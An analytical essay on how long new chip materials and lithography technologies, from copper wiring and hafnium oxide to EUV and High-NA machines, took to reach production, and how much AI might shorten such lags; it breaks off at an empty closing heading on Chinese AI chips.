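The wires that connect transistors used to be aluminium. Engineers knew that copper has about 40 per cent less resistance, but its atoms spread into silicon and ruin it. According to IBM's *Copper interconnects*, chipmakers had failed to use it for more than 30 years. Around the end of 1989, IBM's researchers plated their first wafers in the form that later succeeded, with copper filling trenches cut into the insulator. They soon found that certain additives made the copper grow fastest at the bottom of a trench, which filled it without leaving holes. According to Andricacos, in *Copper On-Chip Interconnections* (1999), the project nearly ended in 1993 and 1994. IBM was short of money and was abandoning the type of chip it had planned to use copper in. The researchers had also paired copper with a new plastic insulator that was too soft for manufacturing.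 They went back to silicon dioxide, and the first products shipped in 1998. IBM says the copper made processors 15 per cent faster.

Strained silicon is silicon whose atoms engineers have pulled apart or pushed together by about 1 per cent, which lets charge move through it more easily. Weiss, in *Science News*, dates an important demonstration at Stanford to 1992, with a gain in speed of as much as twofold. Early researchers grew the silicon on top of a silicon-germanium crystal whose atoms were spaced more widely. For production at 90 nm in 2003, Intel instead placed silicon-germanium at the two ends of one type of transistor and wrapped the other type in a stressed film. Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel strains ahead with 90nm* reports that current rose by 25 per cent in the first type and 10 per cent in the second. These gains were much smaller than the laboratory demonstration had suggested.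 The same article puts the increase in processing cost at 2 per cent.

A resist is the light-sensitive film in which a lithography machine prints its pattern. Older resists needed about one photon for every molecule they changed, and the short-wavelength lamps required for finer patterns were too dim for that. Around 1980, Hiroshi Ito, Grant Willson and Jean Fréchet at IBM devised chemically amplified resists. Light releases a little acid in these resists, and during later baking each acid molecule changes hundreds of others. IBM used such a resist for memory chips in the mid-1980s, but most of the industry adopted the idea about ten years later, together with 248-nanometre lithography.

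| Material | First result | First production | Lag | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hafnium-based insulator with metal gates | 1972 for the oxide on silicon; about 1996 for Intel's search | 2007 | 35 years; 11 from the start of the search | 25% more current, or over five times less leakage |
| Copper wiring | 1989–90 for plated wafers | 1998 | 8 to 9 years; over 30 from the first attempts | 40% less resistance, 15% faster processors |
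| Strained silicon | 1992 | 2003 | 11 years | 10 to 25% more current |
| Chemically amplified resists | About 1980 | Mid-1980s at IBM; mid-1990s elsewhere | About 5 years; about 15 for most chipmakers | Far less light needed, which made finer printing practical |

The lag for the same insulator is either 35 years or 11, depending on the starting date used. Most of the lags, counted from the start of serious work, are close to the 10 to 15 years that Applied Materials and IEEE Spectrum give. Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues (2021), in a report for the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group, say that going from a research paper to large-scale manufacturing also takes 10 to 15 years on average, and longer for some breakthroughs.

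All these figures describe successes. According to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *American Semiconductor Research* (2022), companies need a large portfolio of early ideas for one or two to reach volume production. Many fail when someone has to build a prototype or a pilot line, which costs far more than a laboratory experiment. A material that looks promising today will therefore most likely never reach a fab.

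### The share of research spending

According to Varas and colleagues, no figure exists for the share of semiconductor R&D spending that goes to basic research. Such a figure would at least show how large an effort lies behind these materials. One of their charts labels basic research "15 to 20% of total industry R&D", but their text explains that this is the usual share across whole national economies.

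They attribute 53 per cent of the industry's research and development to chip design, 13 per cent to fabrication, 9 per cent to equipment and about 1 per cent to companies that supply materials. With two smaller items, these shares add up to 82 per cent, which leaves room for the borrowed estimate. The share for materials suppliers is a poor guide to spending on materials research, because Intel and IBM did much of the work on insulators and copper themselves. Spending on basic research is also a poor guide, because it covers many other subjects. Spending also measures effort rather than results, and the first films of hafnium oxide, for example, probably cost very little.

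### What a missing material would have cost

Multiplying the measured gains from copper, strained silicon and the new insulator suggests that these materials made transistors and wiring roughly 1.6 to 1.8 times faster between 1998 and 2007. If the number of transistors doubled every two years, it rose about 23-fold in that time, which under Pollack's rule would by itself have made processors about 4.8 times faster. On a logarithmic scale, the three materials then supplied about a quarter of the combined gain. The true share was probably lower, because this estimate ignores the speed gained from making transistors smaller. Farrar of IBM gave a much higher figure of 60 per cent for innovation at 65 nm, but his category was wider and covered a single generation.

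A share of a quarter or less fits the view that materials are a fairly small driver, but a past share shows little about how chips would have fared without new materials. Bohr and colleagues write that they could have shrunk their transistors to 45 nm without the new insulator, but the smaller transistors would have worked little better than the old ones and used more power. In earlier generations, shrinking had typically raised a transistor's current by about 30 per cent and its leakage threefold. By 2007 any further leakage was unacceptable, so the 25 per cent gain from the new materials replaced most of a generation's usual gain.

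Other companies' choices give a crude test of how long chipmakers could have gone without the new insulator. IBM and its partners planned to introduce it only at 32 nm, one generation after Intel. At a major conference in December 2008, groups presented five 32 nm processes, and Real World Tech's *Process Technology at IEDM 2008* found that all five used the new insulator with metal gates. Chipmakers could evidently do without it for one generation, with some loss of speed and power efficiency, but none of these groups planned to do without it for two. This fits the view that materials research and other chip research are complements, but that one can lag slightly behind the other.

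A better resist doesn't make a transistor faster, so its contribution wouldn't show up in an accounting of performance. But without a resist sensitive enough to the new wavelength, a lithography machine would have printed wafers too slowly to be worth buying.

The contribution of materials may also be growing. Stanford University finds that shrinking transistors has nearly stopped saving cost and energy, and expects further gains from design, materials and ways of combining chips. Koch and Patel (2025), in *TSMC N2 + Next-Gen SoIC, Intel EMIB-T, Meta 3D Stacked Memory*, call the coming decade "the decade of materials", after one dominated by lithography.

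### Old materials and new problems

The history of copper and hafnium oxide gives Forethought's claim a good defense against these objections. Copper has been known since ancient times, and chemists had put hafnium oxide on silicon decades before anyone needed it. When each material was first used in chips depended on when the old material reached its limit and how long the engineering then took. If discovering them earlier would not have brought either into production sooner, basic materials science, in the narrow sense of discovery, was not a bottleneck in these cases. There may also be other known compounds that AI could use without discovering new ones.

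I think this reply is right about discovery, but it does not remove the delay.

 

Intel started with a list of known oxides and still needed 11 years to develop a replacement insulator. It needed the replacement by 2003, when it stopped thinning the old insulator, but didn't have one ready until four years later. The engineering also depended on unexpected discoveries, such as that vibrations slowed electrons in Intel's transistors and that additives made copper fill a trench from the bottom. An AI system that picked hafnium oxide on the first day would have saved part of the search, but it would still have had to find a way to deposit the film, work out why the transistors were slow and identify two suitable metals.

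Forethought's premise therefore holds best if "basic materials science" means only discovery. Most of the slow work then counts as process development, but it takes just as long.

### How far chips could improve

New materials may matter more for future progress than they did in the past. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) gives the working behind its two estimates of the remaining room, which it measures in operations per joule. The hundredfold figure for the current paradigm is a rounding of Epoch AI's estimate of about 200-fold. The millionfold figure comes from Landauer's limit, the least energy that a computer must turn into heat when it erases one bit:

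E = k_B · T · ln 2

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature E is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule is enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. Forethought assumes roughly 10 erasures per 8-bit operation, because two 8-bit numbers go in and only one comes out. That allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about three million times today's 10¹³. The figure for today is reasonable, since Rubin's 8-bit speed and estimated power give slightly less than 10¹³ operations per joule.

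Ordinary circuits probably have less room for improvement. A simple 8-bit multiplier contains 64 gates that combine single bits, plus about 56 small adders, and nearly all of them discard information. If each erases about one bit, a multiplication takes about 120 erasures instead of 10, which leaves room for about a 250,000-fold improvement. Reversible circuits could avoid these extra erasures by keeping their intermediate results, and could in principle go beyond Landauer's limit. *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)*, a post on the blog Splitting Infinity, is sceptical of reversible circuits because they are complicated and make errors harder to correct. It tentatively predicts that chip progress of any kind will end in perhaps 30 years.

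Going from the 200-fold improvement to Forethought's full figure would take a further factor of about 15,000. Much of that would have to come from lower voltages, since the energy needed to switch a transistor rises with the square of the voltage. But at room temperature, the current in a conventional transistor falls at most tenfold for every 60 millivolts taken off the gate, whatever semiconductor the channel is made of, so a better channel material can't lower the voltage very far on its own. Engineers would need a switch that works on a different principle, and most proposals for one involve unfamiliar materials. Most of the remaining improvement therefore seems to require a new kind of switch as well as new materials.

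How long the 200-fold improvement would last depends on the speed of the feedback loop. It amounts to between seven and eight doublings. At one doubling every two years, these would take about 15 years, long enough for a material that entered development today to reach the factory. At one doubling every six months, they would take less than four years, and the next material would arrive several years after that unless AI had shortened the lag by then.

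### Two-dimensional channels and new metals

The 2D materials that may one day replace silicon channels are still at an early stage. In February 2025, Koch and Patel reviewed the latest results and called growing the crystals the basic problem. Most researchers grow them on sapphire and then move them onto silicon, which works in a laboratory but would not suit mass production. Samsung grew a film directly on a 200-millimetre wafer, but it stuck so poorly that the researchers had to hold each crystal down with tiny clips. Samsung's channels were 500 nanometres long, while gates in leading chips measure 10 to 20 nanometres. TSMC joined two transistors into a simple logic circuit and found that a routine patterning step, normally harmless to finished transistors, changed the voltage at which these transistors turned on.

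The transistors in the Design & Reuse announcement are much closer to what a factory needs, but Koch and Patel's comparison suggests how far there is still to go. They thought researchers could barely make one good short-channel transistor, whereas a factory would have to make billions on each of 100,000 wafers a year.

Silicon has meanwhile improved. Engineers had expected silicon transistors to leak too much current with gates shorter than about 10 nanometres, but one that Intel built with a 6-nanometre gate worked well. Koch and Patel think this will delay 2D materials further, because chipmakers won't risk adopting a complex new technology while they have an alternative. Such a delay would do little harm to AI progress, since it would happen only because silicon was still improving.

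New metals are closer to use, and factories already use some of them. Copper needs a barrier layer to keep its atoms out of the surrounding material, and the barrier conducts poorly. In a wire 12 nanometres wide with 2 nanometres of barrier on each side, only two-thirds of the width is copper. Chipmakers are therefore testing metals such as ruthenium and molybdenum, which can work with a thinner barrier or none. TSMC has removed the barrier from the tungsten contacts that connect to the gates in its N2 process. According to Koch and Patel, this reduced the contacts' combined resistance and capacitance by 55 per cent and made a test circuit more than 6 per cent faster.

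## EUV lithography: why the research took decades

Hafnium oxide and copper each took about ten years once companies began serious work on them. EUV lithography took 33 years. A Japanese engineer reported the first EUV images in 1986, and *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) dates the first commercial electronics with EUV-printed chips to 2019. Forethought expects AI to shorten such lags. How much AI could shorten them for lithography machines depends on why EUV took so long.

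### How an EUV machine works

A lithography machine projects a small image of a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of a chip, onto the wafer. Glass and air both absorb EUV light, so an EUV machine uses mirrors instead of lenses and keeps the light in a vacuum. It works as follows:

1. A nozzle shoots droplets of molten tin, each about 25 micrometres wide, into a vacuum chamber. Bits&Chips' *ASML hits 1000 W in EUV source proof of concept* gives the present rate as 60,000 droplets a second.
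2. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet. A much stronger pulse from a carbon dioxide laser then turns the tin into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose many of their electrons. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) puts the temperature at 200,000 °C. The plasma gives off light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.
3. A curved mirror collects this light, and further mirrors spread it evenly over a narrow strip of the mask.
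4. The mask is also a mirror. Its pattern consists of a material that absorbs EUV, so only the gaps reflect light.
5. Another set of mirrors shrinks the pattern to a quarter of its size and projects it onto the wafer, which carries a thin layer of resist. The mask and the wafer move in step until the strip of light has covered an area, or field, of up to 26 by 33 millimetres. The machine then moves the wafer to the next field.
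6. The light changes the resist chemically. Other machines bake the wafer, wash away part of the resist and etch the pattern into the material below.

An ordinary polished surface absorbs nearly all the EUV light that hits it head-on. EUV mirrors therefore have 40 to 50 pairs of silicon and molybdenum layers, and each boundary between layers reflects a little of the light. Each pair is roughly 7 nanometres thick, about half the light's wavelength. Light reflected from one pair travels a full wavelength further than light from the pair above it, so the reflections reinforce each other. A mirror still reflects at most about 70 per cent of the light. After ten mirrors and the mask, only about 2 per cent (0.7¹¹) is left. The German company Zeiss polishes the mirrors to within a fraction of an atom's width, and they take months to produce.

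Because of these losses, the light source has to be very powerful. If a resist needs 20 millijoules of light per square centimetre, a whole 300-millimetre wafer needs 14 joules. If 0.5 per cent of the source's light reaches the wafer, a 250-watt source delivers those 14 joules in 11 seconds, but a 10-watt source takes almost five minutes. According to *Next year there'll be smartphones with EUV chips*, an interview published by TRUMPF, which makes the lasers, EUV becomes cost-efficient at about 125 wafers an hour. That is one every 29 seconds, including the time to move and align the wafer.

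### Why the wavelength had to change

The width of the finest lines that a machine can print in a single exposure is

width = k₁ · λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength and NA is the numerical aperture. The factor k₁ depends on how well engineers match the mask, the lighting and the resist to the pattern. For evenly spaced lines, k₁ cannot go below 0.25, and 0.3 is demanding but realistic in production.

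| Technology | Wavelength | NA | Width at k₁ = 0.3 | Width at k₁ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 193 nm immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 43 nm | 36 nm |
| EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 12 nm | 10 nm |
| High-NA EUV | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 7.4 nm | 6.1 nm |

Immersion machines have water between the lens and the wafer, which allows a numerical aperture (NA) above 1. By the late 2000s, engineers could do little more to improve k₁ or NA. Printing finer lines then required a shorter wavelength or several exposures for each layer.

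Standard EUV is now approaching its limit. It can print lines no narrower than about 10 nanometres, and the gaps between them are equally wide, so the smallest distance at which lines can repeat, called the pitch, is 20.5 nanometres. Cutress (2026), in *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*, shows a roadmap from imec in which standard EUV reaches a pitch of about 21 nanometres at the 2 nm generation and High-NA takes over from there.

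### From the first images to a prototype

Hiroo Kinoshita, an engineer at the Japanese telephone company NTT, presented the first EUV images at a 1986 meeting, where he found the audience "highly skeptical", according to SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita*. The early experiments used light from a synchrotron, a ring in which electrons give off radiation as magnets bend their path, but chip factories needed a much smaller source. The multilayer coatings for the mirrors were also new, and nobody could polish the mirror surfaces accurately enough for a full-size machine.

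In 1990, Bell Labs in the United States used EUV to print lines 50 nanometres wide. Lines in chips then were more than ten times as wide, and chipmakers did not need 50-nanometre lines until well after 2000. For part of the 33 years, EUV was therefore ahead of what chipmakers needed, as hafnium oxide had been. An AI that had perfected EUV in 1995 might have let chipmakers skip several generations of older lithography, but only if transistors, wiring and every other manufacturing step had also been ready for such small dimensions.

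Money was also scarce. Three US national laboratories did much of the early engineering. According to ASML's *Making EUV*, researchers there expected their funds to run out, so they recruited Intel and other chipmakers to support the work. The chipmakers formed a consortium, EUV LLC. Winston, who writes about ASML on Substack, puts the programme's cost at roughly $250 million from 1997. In 2001 the laboratories finished the first prototype that could expose a full field. ASML, which had joined the programme in 1999, says it also completed its own first working prototype in 2001.

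Once chipmakers were paying, the laboratories built the prototype in about four years. The whole programme cost about as much as one EUV machine costs today, before adjusting for inflation. With more money in the late 1980s, researchers could probably have built a prototype several years sooner.

### Waiting for enough light

The prototypes could print fine lines, but only very slowly. In 2006 ASML produced full-field test machines for imec and for a research centre in Albany, New York, with light sources designed to give about 10 watts. It planned 100 watts for its next test machine, the NXE:3100, but by 2012 the six NXE:3100s had reached only 7 to 10 watts.

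| Date and machine | Power planned or needed | Power achieved |
|---|---|---|
| 2012, NXE:3100 test machines | 100 W planned | 7 to 10 W |
| February 2013, newest source in tests | At least 100 to 125 W for production | 40 to 55 W |
| April 2014, machines in use | At least 100 to 125 W, with a goal of 250 W | 10 to 15 W |
| About 2015, machine at TSMC | 250 W goal | 80 W |
| 2017, ASML's production source | 250 W goal | 250 W |

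Forecasts of the start of mass production also slipped. One EUV specialist bet on 2014 and later moved the date to 2016, but the first products came in 2019. *ASML Claims Major EUV Milestone*, a 2017 EE Times report, quotes ASML's Michael Lercel joking that in the early 2010s the date for reaching 250 watts "was always next year".

Better ideas would have sped up the research. Engineers first made EUV light with xenon, and some researchers had to argue hard for tin. Tin turns more of the laser's energy into light of the right wavelength, but it also spatters the mirror that collects the light. heise online's *EUV Lithography* lists this spatter among the old causes of delay. Another important idea was to flatten each tin droplet before the main laser pulse. An AI that could simulate the plasma well might have found both ideas sooner.

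More money would have helped too, at least until about 2012. Cymer, the Californian company that made most of the light sources, was struggling to pay for the work. According to Winston, EUV had also become too expensive for ASML to fund from its own revenue. Intel, TSMC and Samsung then bought shares in ASML and paid for part of its research, and ASML bought Cymer. Laser Focus World's *EUV lithography has yet to find its way into the fab* credits ASML's greater involvement for the 40 to 55 watts of power that Cymer reported in February 2013.

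A year later, however, machines at chipmakers were still running at 10 to 15 watts, and one that ASML had just delivered to TSMC broke down. Nanowerk (2014) estimates that companies and governments had spent $15 to 20 billion on EUV by then. Reliability had replaced money as the main difficulty. A factory needs a source that runs for months, and engineers could only find out what wore out or clogged by running it for a long time.

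The weak light source also slowed research on the rest of the machine, because it limited how many wafers engineers could expose. EE Times reports that by mid-2017, ASML's 14 development machines had exposed more than a million wafers, about half of them in the previous year. In that year, each machine averaged only about 100 wafers a day, when running at 125 an hour would have allowed 3,000. With more machines or a stronger light source, engineers would have discovered faults in masks, resists and mirrors sooner.

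Resists posed a separate problem. An EUV photon carries 14 times as much energy as one from a 193 nm machine, so the same dose contains a fourteenth as many photons. At 20 millijoules per square centimetre, about 14 photons land on each square nanometre, and the resist absorbs only some of them. Some spots get too few by chance, which can leave a line ragged or broken. A larger dose reduces the problem, but the machine needs more power or more time for each wafer. Masks were also difficult, because a flaw buried in their mirror layers can spoil every chip they print.

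The last column of the table gives a judgement of what would have shortened each part of the delay. The evidence for these judgements is indirect, because nobody can rerun the history with more researchers or money.

| Period | What was missing | What would have helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–1997 | Accurate mirrors, a practical light source, money and demand | More funding |
| 1997–2001 | A full-size machine | Perhaps faster design, though the work took only about four years |
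| 2001–2012 | Source power, better masks and resists, and money at the suppliers | More funding and better ideas for the source |
| 2012–2017 | A powerful source that kept running | More experiments, on more machines |
| 2017–2019 | Speed and reliability in volume production | More machines and test wafers |

Demand affected the pace of EUV research throughout. According to *The pace of progress, 4 years later*, a LessWrong post, chipmakers repeatedly put off EUV because short-term alternatives, such as exposing a layer several times, worked well enough. Some of the delay was therefore a choice, and funding and test machines would have come earlier if the need for finer chips had been more urgent.

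### High-NA EUV: a successor to a working machine

High-NA EUV took about seven years to go from commitment to first delivery, even though its makers already had a light source, resists and years of factory experience. ASML committed to the project in late 2016, when it agreed to buy a quarter of the Zeiss division that makes its optics and to help pay for the new mirrors. *TSMC has postponed the introduction of High NA EUV technology* dates the first delivery to the end of 2023. By April 2024, Intel had assembled the 165-ton machine in Oregon and begun calibrating it.

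The larger aperture widens the cone of light, which would make the beams travelling to and from the mask overlap. ASML avoids this by shrinking the pattern eightfold in one direction instead of fourfold. Since the mask stays the same size, each exposure covers 26 by 16.5 millimetres, half the usual field. The largest AI chips nearly fill a full-size field, so chipmakers must either print them in two halves that join precisely or divide them into smaller dies.

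In July 2026 Intel became the first company to ship high-volume processors with layers printed by High-NA machines, in some of its Panther Lake laptop chips, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Intel can print the same layers on standard EUV machines with equal yields, so the product does not depend on High-NA. By September Intel had processed more than a million wafers on High-NA machines, including wafers for testing and research (ASML, 2026).

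Cutress explains that Intel wants its engineers to learn to use the High-NA machine before they need it. Intel had been slow to adopt standard EUV, which caused years of delay. It plans to use High-NA in its 14A generation. Van Gerven (2026) expects 14A to reach volume production in 2028 (*TSMC embraces high-NA EUV*).

TSMC will not use High-NA in the nodes it plans for 2029. It will start using it in volume in 2030, as will Samsung. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reiterates it doesn't need High-NA EUV for 1.4nm-class process technology* quotes TSMC's Kevin Zhang saying the company wants to adopt High-NA when it brings the "maximum return on investment". Cutress cites an estimate that one High-NA exposure costs about two and a half times as much as a standard one. At that price, a High-NA exposure usually saves money if it replaces three standard exposures, but not if it replaces two.

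Van den hove of imec had expected about three years from the first High-NA machine to high-volume manufacturing. Intel met that target, but only for some layers of one product. Most of the benefit will come later, when chipmakers design processes that need the machine. Even then, makers of large chips will have to work with half-size fields for some time. ASML (2026) and TSMC are leading an effort to introduce masks twice as long, which would restore the full field. They aim for a pilot line by 2031 and production by 2033. Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML's $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026) reports that the longer masks could increase the machines' output by 40 per cent.

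AI could help design the optics, masks and joining methods, but that alone would not lead TSMC to use a machine that costs more than it saves. TSMC would have more reason to adopt High-NA early if AI made the machine cheaper or customers would pay much more for denser chips.

### China's attempt to catch up

Export controls prevent China from buying EUV machines, so it is trying to build its own. Its engineers know that the technology works and roughly how ASML solved the main problems. Reuters, citing people familiar with the secret project, reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had completed a prototype early that year, about six years into a government programme. The machine generated EUV light but had not made working chips.

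The team relied heavily on ASML's past work. Reuters' sources said that copying the machines would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML engineers on the team. The team also uses parts from older ASML machines. About 100 recent graduates take components apart and reassemble them to learn how they work. The optics remain the main weakness, because Chinese institutes have struggled to match Zeiss's mirrors.

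The government's target for working chips is 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. In August 2026, *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described the machine as a prototype that had made no chips. In October, a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented a separate 15-watt EUV light source. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts this source three to five years from mass production. The light sources in ASML's machines had about the same power in early 2014, five years before the first EUV products.

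Forecasts about Chinese lithography are very uncertain. In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that China would make immersion machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s. A month later, news broke that a Shanghai company had begun producing them, according to *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). But the company planned to make only about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Potkin reports in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* that the machines need more testing and remain far behind ASML's. The forecast about commercial scale could therefore still be right.

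| | Original EUV | High-NA EUV | China's EUV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1986, first images | 2016, ASML's commitment | About 2019, government programme |
| First complete machine | 2001, prototype | End of 2023 | Early 2025, prototype |
| First chips | 2019, in products | 2026, some layers of a product | 2028 target; 2030 more likely |
| Start to machine | 15 years | 7 years | 6 years |
| Machine to chips | 18 years | Under 3 years | 3 to 5 years, forecast |
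| Total | 33 years | About 10 years | 9 to 11 years, forecast |

The three columns measure somewhat different things. ASML delivered High-NA as a commercial machine, not a rough prototype, and working test chips in China would not amount to mass production. Still, both later projects suggest that a well-funded group needs about ten years even after others have solved the basic problems. Knowing those solutions from the start, or having an AI that found them quickly, might therefore have saved roughly twenty of the original 33 years.

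Better AI could shorten the remaining ten years, because engineers on both projects still had many problems to think through. Export controls also slow the Chinese team by depriving it of parts that ASML can order. But mirrors take months to make, and a team that finds a fault in one has to wait for the next. Faster thinking can reduce how often this happens, though each new mirror would still take months unless someone also found a quicker way to make them.

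### Stronger light for existing machines

ASML's research can reach factories much sooner when it improves a machine that already works. For example, a redesigned laser raised the best speed of EUV machines in ASML's own factory from 104 to 140 wafers an hour in about a year, between 2017 and 2018.

In February 2026 the company announced a larger step, a light source of 1,000 watts compared with 600 in its best current machines. Its engineers fire stronger laser pulses, raise the droplet rate from 60,000 to 100,000 a second and shape the droplets more carefully before the main pulse. The laser fires 300,000 pulses a second in total, or three for each droplet, according to Heise online. Machines could process 330 wafers an hour by 2030, according to a Reuters report on SemiWiki. They now process 220, according to TechSpot, and the new source is compatible with existing hardware. Two-thirds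 more power would raise output by only half, because a machine also spends time moving and aligning wafers.

The planned wait from demonstration to factory is therefore about four years, much less than for a new kind of machine. But the main benefit is that each machine can process more wafers, which increases chip production rather than improving chip technology. Chipmakers could also use the extra light to give each wafer a larger dose, which would help them print the finest patterns with fewer defects but would reduce the gain in speed.

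Stronger sources will also eventually bring smaller returns. Bits&Chips' *XLight gets federal boost for EUV source*, an article about a company developing a rival source, explains that above 1,000 watts, the machine's wafer acceleration and the resist's sensitivity will limit output. ASML's engineers can work on the acceleration, but the resist's sensitivity depends on materials research.

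## What chipmakers do when a component is late

*Lens problems scupper 157nm* (2003) reported that the industry expected to have EUV machines for chips due in 2009. The first products with EUV-printed layers came in 2019. In the meantime, chipmakers still fitted more transistors onto each chip because engineers found other ways to print finer lines. These workarounds help test whether the stages of chip research are substitutes or complements.

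### Water instead of a shorter wavelength

Machines that used 157 nm light were late, as EUV machines were. In 2003 the most advanced chip factories used 193 nm light, and chipmakers planned to switch to 157 nm in 2007 and later to EUV. Existing lens materials absorb too much light at 157 nm, so lens makers turned to calcium fluoride crystals. Light travels through these crystals at slightly different speeds depending on its polarisation, a flaw called birefringence that blurs the image.

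Burnett, Levine and Shirley explain in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that the flaw is intrinsic to cubic crystals, so even a perfect crystal has it. Peter Silverman, who ran Intel's development of lithography equipment, recalled that everybody had blamed stress in the crystals and expected stress-free ones to solve the problem. Designers could cancel the flaw by combining crystals in two orientations, but good crystals took about three months to make, and the discovery delayed development by 6 to 12 months. The masks and their protective films were also behind schedule.

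Intel dropped 157 nm lithography in May 2003. By then, machine makers alone had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it, according to estimates in *The 157-nm Good/Bad News from Intel* (Lin, 2003). The German lens maker Schott disagreed with Intel, insisting it could deliver suitable lenses by 2007.

The replacement was 193 nm immersion lithography. Light slows down in the water between the lens and the wafer, and its wavelength shrinks from λ to λ/n, where n is the refractive index. With n = 1.44, light of 193 nm has a wavelength of 134 nm in the water, shorter than the 157 nm that chipmakers had wanted. Water also raises the numerical aperture, which is

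NA = n · sin θ

where θ is half the angle of the cone of light that reaches the wafer. Lin (2006), in *Optical lithography*, uses a sin θ of 0.93, close to the practical maximum, and gets an NA of 1.34. The table compares the three options at k₁ = 0.3, on the assumption that a 157 nm machine would have had the same NA as the best dry 193 nm machine.

| Option | NA | Narrowest line |
|---|---|---|
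| 193 nm, dry | 0.93 | 62 nm |
| 157 nm, dry | 0.93 | 51 nm |
| 193 nm with water | 1.35 | 43 nm |

Lin also explains why immersion needed less new research. A photon's energy is proportional to the light's frequency. Water changes the light's speed and wavelength but not its frequency, so masks, lenses and resists respond to it as before. Light from a 157 nm laser has a higher frequency, so all three would have needed new materials.

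Engineers still had to stop the water from leaving bubbles, stains and particles on the wafer. In one of Lin's tests, soaking the wafer after exposure cut stain defects from 170 to 70. With several remedies combined, a typical batch averaged 4.8 defects per wafer, but the last remedy, exposing the chips in a special order, reduced output by about 15 per cent.

Immersion developed quickly. It was only a potential concept in early 2002, according to *Status of 157-nm optical lithography* (2005). In January 2004, more than 350 people from 120 companies met to compare the options. They chose immersion as the most likely method for manufacturing in 2007 and 2009, Hogan reports in *Forum Suggests Lithography Driven to Drink*. ASML delivered its first immersion machine for volume production in 2006. Its next model, with an NA of 1.35, could print features of 36.5 nm, according to *ASML Ships TWINSCAN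 XT:1900i Lithography System for Volume Production* (2007). Chipmakers got finer lines than 157-nm lithography was expected to print, at about the time they had planned to adopt it.

### Printing one layer in several passes

Immersion soon reached its own limit. The cone of light was already about as wide as it could be, and nobody had a suitable fluid with a much higher refractive index than water. In 2006 Lin wrote that printing 32 nm lines with water immersion would require splitting each pattern into two coarser ones. *TWINSCAN* (Timings, 2021) describes how chipmakers adopted this method, known as double patterning, while they waited for EUV.

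The simplest version uses two exposures. Suppose a chip needs lines that repeat every 50 nm, but the machine cannot print them closer together than 80 nm. Engineers first print and etch every second line, 100 nm apart. They then coat the wafer with resist again and print the missing lines in the gaps. If the second set lands slightly to one side, some gaps become too narrow and others too wide.

Self-aligned double patterning avoids most of this risk. The lithography machine prints a row of temporary ridges, and another machine covers them with a thin, even film. An etching step removes the film from the flat surfaces, which leaves a thin wall on each side of every ridge. Engineers then remove the ridges and use the walls, two for each ridge, as the pattern. Quadruple patterning repeats the process with the walls as the new ridges and produces four lines for each original ridge.

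The table gives a simplified count of the steps. It starts from the theoretical limit of an immersion machine, where lines repeat every 72 nm, and leaves out coating, cleaning and measurement.

| Method | Smallest repeat distance | Exposures | Films added | Etching and removal steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single exposure | 72 nm | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Two exposures | 36 nm | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
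| Self-aligned double | 36 nm | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Self-aligned quadruple | 18 nm | 1 | 2 | 7 | 10 |

The self-aligned methods produce only long parallel lines, so chipmakers need more exposures to cut them into useful pieces. Designers also have to arrange their circuits to fit these lines.

Faster machines made up for some of the time that a second exposure added. ASML's new platform of 2008 raised output by 30 per cent, to just over 200 wafers an hour. It could therefore finish about 100 double-exposure layers an hour, still fewer than the roughly 155 single-exposure layers the old platform could finish. By 2021 the best immersion machines could expose 295 wafers an hour, or almost 150 double-exposure layers. Thirteen years of improvement had almost made up for the time taken by the second exposure, but chipmakers still had to pay for the extra etching and films.

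Extra steps also reduce yield, the share of chips that work. If, for example, a process had 60 extra steps and each ruined 0.5 per cent of the chips, together they would ruin about a quarter. Extra steps also slow research. If each extra pass took a day, 20 passes would add almost three weeks to every learning cycle, the round of making test wafers, measuring them and changing the process.

### Intel's 10 nm delay

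Intel's 10 nm process is the best-known case of multiple patterning going badly. Intel planned to sell 10 nm processors in 2016 but did not ship them in volume until 2019. The closest wires repeat every 36 nm, the theoretical limit of double patterning, so Intel used quadruple patterning for them. In 2018 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told investors that some features needed as many as five or six passes and that this was hurting yields.

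Intel's delay had other causes besides multiple patterning. Intel was trying to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area in a single generation, while also introducing cobalt wiring and a new position for the transistor contacts. TSMC was less ambitious. It spaced its closest wires 40 nm apart, which double patterning can achieve, and began volume production of its 7 nm process in 2018. That process had a similar transistor density to Intel's and used no EUV in its first version. TSMC therefore used the same workaround with very little delay, compared with three years at Intel.

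Customers could also switch suppliers. In 2019, instead of waiting for Intel, they could buy processors from its rival AMD, whose chips were made by TSMC. A delay at one company slows an industry much less when another company has chosen an easier route.

AI chips also became much faster without EUV. By Dally's figures for peak speed, Nvidia's A100 of 2020, made on TSMC's 7 nm process, was about 310 times as fast as the K20X of 2012. None of Nvidia's chips from the K20X through the A100 were made with EUV. On a logarithmic scale, that is two-thirds of the gain from the K20X to the B200. The speedup came partly from the denser transistors that multiple patterning allowed and partly from number formats and matrix instructions.

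### Chinese AI chips made without EUV

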